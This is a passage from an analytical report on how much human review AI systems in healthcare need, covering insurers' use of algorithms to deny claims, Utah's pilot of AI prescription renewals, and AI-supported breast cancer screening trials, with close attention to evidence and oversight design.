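It is unclear whether an eventual federal ban would cover the insurance laws. The framework would leave states free to enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. A rule that only a doctor may refuse care looks much like the insurance regulation states have carried out for generations, while a rule that opens an algorithm to inspection looks more like AI regulation. By this reasoning, Arizona's law should be the safest of those in the table, since its duty falls on the medical director and would apply even if the insurer used no software. States that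 want their laws to survive a ban therefore have a further reason to regulate the decision rather than the technology.

Concern about AI crosses party lines. In a Fox News poll cited by KFF Health News, 63% of voters were "very" or "extremely" concerned about AI, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. Republican-led Texas and Democratic-led California both restrict how insurers may use it.

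### Whether the laws change how often insurers refuse

Legislators hoped these laws would reduce wrongful denials. Drozd argued that requiring clinicians to review medical necessity makes it more likely that insurers will pay more claims. This is plausible, since a refusal that takes ten minutes of a doctor's time costs the insurer more than one that takes a second, and refusing a cheap test may cost more than paying for it. But he was making a legal argument and had no data on denials before and after a law.

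Comparing denial rates from one year to the next is not enough to measure the laws' effect. Most of the laws have been in force for less than two years. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials everywhere, which makes it harder to compare states that have a law with states that don't. A lower rate of clinical denials might only mean that insurers had reclassified some refusals as administrative, or that doctors had stopped requesting treatments they expected insurers to refuse. And if a law led clinicians to check the software's refusals more carefully, their decisions might improve with little change in the denial rate.

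Because ERISA exempts self-funded plans from these state laws, researchers could test whether the laws reduce denials. In any state with such a law, the same insurer handles claims both for people the law protects and for people in self-funded plans. If denials fell only among the people it protects after the law took effect, the law would be the most likely explanation. Researchers would need each group's denials by reason, the share that patients appealed and won, and an independent clinician's review of a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. That review would also show how often unappealed denials were wrong, which is the number missing from the argument about nH Predict.

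## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

State insurance laws let software approve care but reserve refusals for a clinician. Utah is testing a similar division for prescriptions. Doctronic's AI system may recommend renewing a patient's existing prescription, but must refer any request it will not approve to a doctor. A wrong approval is more dangerous here than in insurance, where the usual loss is money, because the patient may keep taking a drug that has begun to harm them. Utah therefore has doctors check the approvals too, and plans to phase out that check if the AI does well.

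Utah used a regulatory sandbox to let an AI renew prescriptions without a licence. In a sandbox, a regulator suspends some rules for a company for a limited time, under agreed conditions. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. The Office cannot suspend a rule alone, so the Division of Professional Licensing also signed the agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. The service opened in January 2026.

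Utah's trial is meant to help people who run out of medicine because they can't easily get a doctor to renew it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of missed medication to obstacles in getting the prescription, in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state promised to track whether patients took their medicine more reliably, along with safety and cost, and to publish the results, in the Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

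### How a request passes through the system

Doctronic's AI can renew about 190 common medicines, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days. A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the drug, and the AI may not change the dose or otherwise alter the treatment. It also may not renew controlled substances, such as opioids.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed although it is titled a draft, sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. A patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside company, and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label matches the patient's. It then queries Surescripts, a national database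 of prescriptions. If a newer prescription shows a different dose, the request goes to a doctor.

Next, the AI asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and blood tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or refers the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician in person or by video.

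Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the only professional who handles every renewal before the patient takes the drug. A pharmacist can spot an odd dose, but did not take the patient's history and may have no way to tell whether the AI asked the right questions.

### How the state withdraws physician review

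In phase one, a Utah-licensed doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so there is a human in the loop. In phase two, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review each one afterwards. In phase three, doctors review a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month. From phase two onwards the doctors are on the loop, and a doctor who finds a mistake will have to reach a patient who may already have taken the drug.

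Published accounts differ on whether phase one covers the first 250 cases in the whole pilot or in each class of drug. Under the signed agreement, it covered the first 250 patients overall, but the state has since changed this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now leaves phase one separately, after its own 250 prescriptions and only with the Office's approval. A summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), already described a count by drug class in January, so the change may date from around the launch.

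Requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each drug group is much safer than requiring 250 overall. Under the old rule, the first 250 requests might have included 100 for blood pressure drugs and only three for blood thinners, and the AI would then have begun renewing blood thinners unchecked after just three reviewed cases. The original drug list has at least nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, moving the whole list out of phase one will take at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions.

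Accounts also differ on phase two. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients and sets a 10% sample only in phase three. The Office's list of changes to the contract does not include reduced review in phase two.

The original agreement names the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion Health, does set pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to agree with physicians on over 98% of its first 250 requests and over 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Legion's AI renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, and must hand the patient to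 a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

A third company, Nolla Health, has permission to issue first prescriptions for acne. Its pilot follows the same three stages with fewer patients (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

| Pilot | Doctor approves each case first | Doctor reviews each case afterwards | Doctor reviews a sample |
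|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (about 190 common drugs) | Originally 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion (psychiatric drugs) | 250 requests, over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Random sample each month |
| Nolla (new acne treatments) | 100 patients | 500 patients | Sample each week |

A pass mark makes it harder for a regulator to approve a company without proper scrutiny, but it also means that a company whose own doctors do the reviewing could lose its permission to automate if a fifth doctor objects. A high agreement rate may also mean only that reviewers have stopped looking closely.

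### The first five months

Before the trial, the main evidence for Doctronic's system was the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. But the study tested how well the AI diagnosed new complaints, a different task from judging whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

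The state published results on renewals in May 2026, covering the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, which raised the share that at least one doctor agreed with to 97%. The doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720. The first doctor would have signed about 655 of these and wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result, on the other 65. A second doctor would have signed about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither would sign. The AI escalated the other 280 requests, and doctors thought about 87 of them could have gone through. The doctors therefore judged the AI too cautious somewhat more often than too ready to renew.

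The 91% figure is how often one doctor, working from the information the AI had gathered, would have approved the renewal. It is the figure that matters for deciding whether to withdraw review, because it implies that a doctor initially held up about one recommendation in eleven in phase one. The 97% figure is how often at least one of two doctors found the AI's recommendation acceptable. Because doctors also disagree with each other, this is a reasonable test of whether the AI stays within the range of ordinary medical opinion.

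But the second figure could not have been lower than the first, because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned. Suppose second doctors had read all the recommendations and had also objected to 9%. They shared the first doctor's objection in 3% of cases, so they would have objected to another 6% that the first doctor had approved. The same performance could then be described as 85% agreement if both doctors had to agree with the AI, 91% if only the first had to, or 97% if either one was enough.

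The state told the medical board in its *Healthcare AI* slides that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that is right, it supports Doctronic more strongly than the 97% figure does. But the slides include no figures for this claim, and the second reviews could not have supplied them, because a fair measure of agreement between doctors requires two doctors to read the easy cases too.

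On either figure, Doctronic would miss Legion's 98% mark. Its AI isn't necessarily worse than Legion's, because Doctronic covers a much wider range of drugs and some disagreements, such as a reviewer wanting one more blood test, don't indicate a dangerous error. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreement cases from the first three months as "minor-to-moderate" at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

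The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, which can automate renewals only if the doctors mostly agree with its AI. They may have been scrupulous, but the state shouldn't have to assume so. It has begun an independent evaluation. The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness and the patient did not mention it, a careful reviewer could approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement with the AI. An evaluator could find such omissions by having an independent doctor interview a random sample of the same patients from scratch.

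The escalation figures also create a temptation to make the system less cautious. Doctronic's other co-founder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. But in its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Tuning the system would also make the first 250 cases in a group weaker evidence, because the doctors would have reviewed them under the old settings.

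No one yet knows whether the service improves patients' health. After about three months, the Office had no robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It had anecdotes about convenience, such as service at any hour and in several languages.

### What 250 safe cases can prove

In the same three-month update, the Office wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is more reassuring if there were many cases, but news reports on the five-month results don't give the number. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

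Suppose that a renewal causes serious harm with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the statistical rule of three, after 250 cases without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 such cases, it could be as high as about 0.3%, or 300 seriously harmed patients per 100,000 renewals. The real rate may be far lower, but to show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 cases without serious harm.

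Phase one cannot establish even the 1.2% figure for the AI alone, because a doctor checks each renewal before it takes effect. A clean record in phase one would show that the AI and the doctor are reasonably safe together. Better evidence about the AI would come from the recommendations that doctors stopped, with an independent judgement of what would have happened otherwise. Phase two will test the AI's own decisions, but some harms will appear only after the review is over. For example, a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel well when the doctor reads the file.

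Sampling in phase three will catch rare errors only slowly. If three of 3,000 renewals in a month were dangerous, doctors who reviewed a random 10% would have about a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three. At 5%, the chance would be about 14%. Phase three is therefore much better suited to noticing that the AI has become worse in general than to protecting a particular patient.

None of this shows that the AI is more dangerous than the doctors it would replace, because the doctors' rate of harmful renewals is also unknown and the agreement provides no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way.

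### The medical board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state asking it to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it after it had started. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, complained that officials had in effect told the board it had no say. The board argued that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient, because the dose may need changing, side effects may have appeared, or the drug may no longer work.

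The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They concluded that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" and reminded the board that its role is advisory.

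This is a good answer only for phase one. If the programme is safe because a doctor reviews every renewal, there is little reason to expect it to stay safe when doctors stop. The state does require evidence that the AI is consistently safe first, but the argument then depends on the quality of that evidence, and the board had good reason to want to help judge it.

The board's description of a renewal is also somewhat idealised. Many doctors approve refills from a queue without speaking to the patient. Doctronic's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* cites Bob Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who considers it a waste of doctors' time to make patients call and wait for a routine cholesterol drug. An AI that asks every patient about side effects may well be more thorough than a tired doctor clicking through 60 requests at the end of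 the day.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, raises a better objection. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient, and may then find a problem unrelated to the drug. Even a flawless renewal system would eliminate some of these visits. The agreement's limit on consecutive renewals reduces the loss, but how much depends on the number of renewals the state allows for each drug.

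Relations have since improved. The board set up a working group that meets with the Office and comments on new proposals. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### The dispute over health records

Surescripts can show that a patient collected their blood pressure tablets, but it does not reliably show that a later blood test found failing kidneys or that a hospital then told the patient to stop taking the tablets. Critics wanted Doctronic to consult the patient's health record, where a doctor would look for this information.

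The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three options in a memorandum of 6 May. It could forbid renewals unless Doctronic obtained the record or the patient accepted a free video visit. It could require Doctronic to recommend one or the other, while letting patients decline and recording their reasons. Or it could change nothing. The Office recommended the second option.

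Its main argument is that ordinary care often works without full records too. Emergency doctors and telehealth services prescribe for patients they don't know, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file. A strict rule would also exclude some of the people the trial is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The Office concedes that these comparisons have limits. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and missing records matter most in long-term illness.

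The memorandum is less convincing on the drug list. It argues that records matter less here because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it later calls for current laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a common diuretic. It also identifies kidney tests as relevant for metformin, a diabetes drug on the original list. For drugs like these, the case for the stricter option is stronger than the Office acknowledges. A rule that required records for only perhaps 20 medicines would have preserved most of the access.

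The Office also proposed a doctor's visit at about 90 days for patients on some blood thinners, and it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Flecainide has since come off the list, along with butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines.

### Who answers for a mistake

The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice. The terms also denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office's May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Its later guidance bars companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to self-insure or buy malpractice cover that extends to AI.

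This makes an injured patient more likely to find someone able to pay, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. But because Doctronic both developed and deploys the AI, it cannot blame a supplier for the AI or a hospital for misusing it.

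A licensed physician's name will still appear on every prescription, including those that no physician has seen in advance. In the original agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing promised not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. That promise is hard to reconcile with the state's claim in its guidance that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". A patient who reads the label could reasonably assume that the named doctor made the decision. Utah is more open about this than Cigna was about its batches of denials, since anyone can read the agreement, but the signature is no better evidence that a doctor examined the case.

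### Federal law and the newer pilots

Utah can suspend only its own rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that makes treatment decisions, and federal law also limits who may prescribe. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

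The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law. The system would need authorisation from the state as well as approval, clearance or authorisation from the FDA. These requirements are stricter than those for Utah's trial, which relies on the state's permission alone.

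Utah has also gone beyond renewals. Nolla's AI assesses photographs of a patient's face along with clinical information, then chooses a cream or other topical treatment from a fixed set. It cannot prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. By the rule of three, if 100 patients were treated without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%; with 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. Smaller samples are defensible when the likely harm is a rash, but Nolla's AI also has to recognise when a spot isn't acne, without an earlier doctor's diagnosis to rely on.

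Two more pilots had approval but had not started by early October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women. The state has also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool received at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss, which it left off its first list for safety reasons.

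In July 2026 Doctronic was still in phase one, with doctors reviewing every renewal, though the company expected to move to fully automatic refills soon. Its first 12-month term ended in October. The Office can choose to grant up to two one-year extensions. It must also approve each group of medicines before doctors stop checking that group's renewals in advance.

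## Breast cancer screening with one human reader instead of two

Utah may stop checking AI prescription renewals in advance after 250 in each drug group have been reviewed. The evidence for reducing human review is much stronger in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned over 100,000 women to either two human readers or AI-supported screening that usually used only one, then followed them for two years to see which cancers each method had missed.

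### Double reading

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer it to women without symptoms, so nearly all the scans are normal. In Britain, fewer than 1% show signs of cancer, Zhang (2026) reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. A radiologist may read hundreds of scans a week and can easily miss one of the few cancers among them. European guidelines therefore recommend double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological*.

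In Germany, two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, where they decide whether to recall the woman for more tests (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

Two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 showing that screening detected about 70% of cancers. The rest are mostly interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. Some were visible on the earlier scan, and others grew later.

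Double reading also takes a lot of specialist time. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, which means some 4.2 million readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. AI can reduce the work by replacing the second reader on every scan. Other radiologists then decide the cases where the software's result differs from the remaining reader's. Or AI can sort the scans by risk, so that only the riskiest get two human readers. A programme can also add AI as a third reader, but this saves no labour.

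### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested sorting scans by risk within Sweden's national screening programme. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and its final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026 (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

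About 90% of scans went to a single reader, so radiologists did about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The measured reduction was 44.2%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that describes the trial's three main analyses.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
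| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

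The trial's main purpose was to compare interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method narrowly passed. The 12% difference could easily be chance, although AusDoc's headline treats it as an effect of AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper that strongly favours the method, also describes the reduction as non-significant.

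The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity includes every cancer found at screening, even those that would never have caused harm. For every 1,000 women, AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers at screening, while only about 0.2 fewer appeared over the next two years. The other 1.2 may be cancers that would have surfaced later, in which case finding them early could save lives. But some might never have caused harm, and finding those, known as overdiagnosis, exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

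According to the position paper, the benefit is probably real because most of the extra cancers found were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but the numbers are small, and some invasive tumours grow too slowly to cause harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

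MASAI supports removing the second reader from scans that the software rates as lower risk, provided that the remaining radiologist has the software's help. It doesn't show that one unaided radiologist is as good as two, because the trial removed a reader and added the software's help at the same time. It also cannot show what would happen with no reader, because a radiologist looked at every scan and the trial's totals don't show how many cancers radiologists caught on scans the software had given a low score.

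### Scans that no radiologist reads

Germany's PRAIM study gives a better idea of what the last human reader contributes. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each scan, radiologists chose whether to use a viewer with AI support. The software tagged 57% of scans as "normal". For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted radiologists to look again if they had judged the scan clear. Two radiologists still read every scan, including those tagged normal.

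Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women. This is weaker evidence than MASAI's because the study was not randomised. Some radiologists read the scans tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. The researchers, some of whom worked for Vara, which makes the software, adjusted for this statistically and checked the adjustment in several ways. Before the adjustment, the difference was smaller, with 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women found with AI support and 6.0 without it. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never spread, made up about 0.6 of the 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too.

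In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, 1.2% of all the cancers found in the group. If nobody had read the normal-tagged scans, the programme would have missed those 20 cancers, at least for a time, and 1,885 women would have avoided a false alarm. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these scans, so reading them all twice takes about 3,400 hours, or roughly 170 hours for each cancer found.

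Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a programme in which radiologists skip these scans. Compared with ordinary double reading, it would still find 16.7% more cancers and recall 15% fewer women.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD reached a similar result by having two radiologists and an AI judge the same scans. One radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about 2% fewer, which was within the study's limit for "no worse" (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*). "AI alone" is slightly misleading, because radiologists still reviewed the scans the AI flagged at a consensus conference.

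Both results come from programmes in which radiologists read the scans, and their reading also served as a check on the software. In PRAIM, it immediately revealed the 20 cancers that the AI had missed. If nobody reads the scans that the AI tags as normal, a fault that lets through 200 cancers instead of 20 may become apparent only as women fall ill over the next few years. Reading a random 5% of those scans would help. The sample would contain about one cancer if the AI had missed 20 and about ten if it had missed 200, which should be enough to alert staff to the fault.

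### What the rules require of the human reader

In Germany, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every screening mammogram. The CE mark on Vara's software lets the company sell it in the European Union but doesn't change that requirement. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading may replace double reading. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, which is much less strict than requiring a radiologist to read each scan. In Sweden, by contrast, many regions have already started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

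Britain's National Health Service (NHS) also requires two readers, as BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports. It is now testing alternatives in a trial called EDITH, which began on 23 November 2026 with £10 million of funding (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)). The trial register's entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres and describes three groups:

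- Two human experts read each scan, as now.
- One expert reads each scan, and AI acts as the second reader.
- AI sorts the scans first. One expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood.

Disagreements go to another expert or a panel, as do all scans that the AI rates as very likely to show cancer. At least one person reads every scan, so even this trial will not test fully automated reading. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This presumably means decisions to recall a woman, because when one expert and the AI both consider a scan clear, no second person needs to read it. Women can opt out beforehand and have two people read their scans.

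In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, and federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret it. Automation would therefore usually remove the only human reader. American programmes can learn more from the Korean study AI-STREAM, in which single readers found 13.8% more cancers with AI than without it. The FDA has authorised a fully automated screening system for diabetic eye disease, which detected 87.2% of cases in a trial of 900 people and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease. But fully automating mammography would require a change in the mammography rules as well as FDA approval of a product.

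### Why screening is easier to test than most decisions

Screening programmes can find out whether their decisions were right. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and follow-up reveals the cancers that appear after an all-clear, so researchers in MASAI could count the missed cancers in both groups. Insurers have no equivalent, because nobody systematically checks the denials that patients don't appeal.

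The remaining radiologist also sees the original images, and so can find a cancer the software missed, as happened 20 times in PRAIM. Doctronic's doctors, by contrast, judged renewals from what the AI had asked the patient, so they could not easily notice a question it had not asked.

Financial incentives differ too, because a public health service that saves money on reading scans will also pay to treat the cancers it misses, while an insurer that refuses care may never bear the cost of a mistake.

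Researchers tested the method before its wide adoption, but many Swedish regions had already begun to introduce it when the results on interval cancers came out. Those regions knew that AI-supported reading found more cancers at screening, but not yet how many it missed. In Britain, University of Cambridge researchers are helping to lead the EDITH trial. Zhang reports that the university said when it announced the trial that the NHS will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

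### When the reader knows that the software found nothing

A radiologist who knows that the software rates a scan as low risk may look at it less carefully. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans the software tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those with no tag. The difference could reflect automation bias, but easy scans also take less time to read, and the study had no reading times without AI for comparison.

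The cancers found in normal-tagged scans are better evidence, and somewhat worrying because radiologists found fewer in the AI group. They found 0.13 per 1,000 such scans, compared with 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, where neither reader used the AI viewer. But these rates are based on 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists may have moved the more suspicious scans to their usual software. Readers in both groups also sent about 5% of normal-tagged scans to a consensus conference, so those in the AI group had not stopped questioning the tag.

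Radiologists didn't defer to the safety net either, and rejected 1,156 of its 2,233 alerts (52%). The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were cancers, but the study's follow-up should show this. The safety net protects the reader's independence by showing its alert only after they have reached a conclusion. The "normal" tag is visible from the start, and a programme could reduce the risk of bias by hiding it until then too.

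MASAI provides the best reply to this objection. Its results already reflect any complacency among its radiologists, and the AI group still did no worse on interval cancers. But these radiologists worked in a programme that had long used double reading, so the trial doesn't show how well people will read after ten years with AI, or after training with it from the start. Laboratory experiments on wrong AI advice and skill loss give some cause for concern.

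### Other populations and later software

MASAI tested one product in one country. Programmes differ in whom they screen, how often, and how readily they recall women. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74, while Britain starts inviting them between 50 and 53. Britain also screens every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear. Radiologists recalled about 2% of women in MASAI and 4% in PRAIM. A risk threshold that works well in one programme may therefore send too many or too few scans to a second reader in another.

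The results so far are fairly consistent. PRAIM used mammography machines from five manufacturers, and the estimated detection rate rose by 12% to 23% in every subgroup of age, breast density and screening round. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell. In MASAI, sensitivity among women with extremely dense breasts was also higher in the AI group, at 71.1% against 60%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). But averages can be similar even when AI performs poorly in smaller groups. EDITH will compare results by ethnicity and socioeconomic status as well as age and breast density, and will randomly assign different AI products to different centres.

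Software updates are harder to deal with. Vara released ten during PRAIM, three of which changed the AI models, so the published results are an average over several versions. Running a new trial for each version is impractical. MASAI's final results appeared more than three years after it enrolled its last participant, and by then a developer may have replaced the software several times. A programme can instead run each new version on stored scans from women whose later diagnoses are on record, and compare the results with the old version's before switching. This takes days, but it doesn't test how radiologists respond to the software. The programme would then have to monitor recalls and detected cancers after each update, and wait for interval cancers to appear. One of EDITH's aims is to develop such a monitoring system for national use.

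The programme also needs enough radiologists to return to double reading if an update goes wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes EDITH but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. A health service that uses AI to avoid filling vacancies may be unable to bring back the second reader when the monitoring shows that it should.

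## Experiments on whether professionals catch AI errors and keep their skills

A screening programme can bring back the second reader only if somebody notices the software has gone wrong and enough radiologists can still read mammograms without it. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly with doctors who read images. Many professionals, including some with long experience, follow AI advice they would have recognised as wrong on their own. It is less clear whether they also lose skill, because the main studies disagree.

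### Wrong suggestions on medical images

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system had suggested a grade for each scan, but the researchers had simulated the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

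When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level graded about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%, according to Sánchez. Part of this gap exists because right suggestions help, so the harm compared with having no advice is probably smaller. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. It is hard to know which way these differences bias the result. Radiologists might take more care with real patients, but they have less reason to be on guard when one suggestion in several hundred is wrong than when 12 in 40 are.

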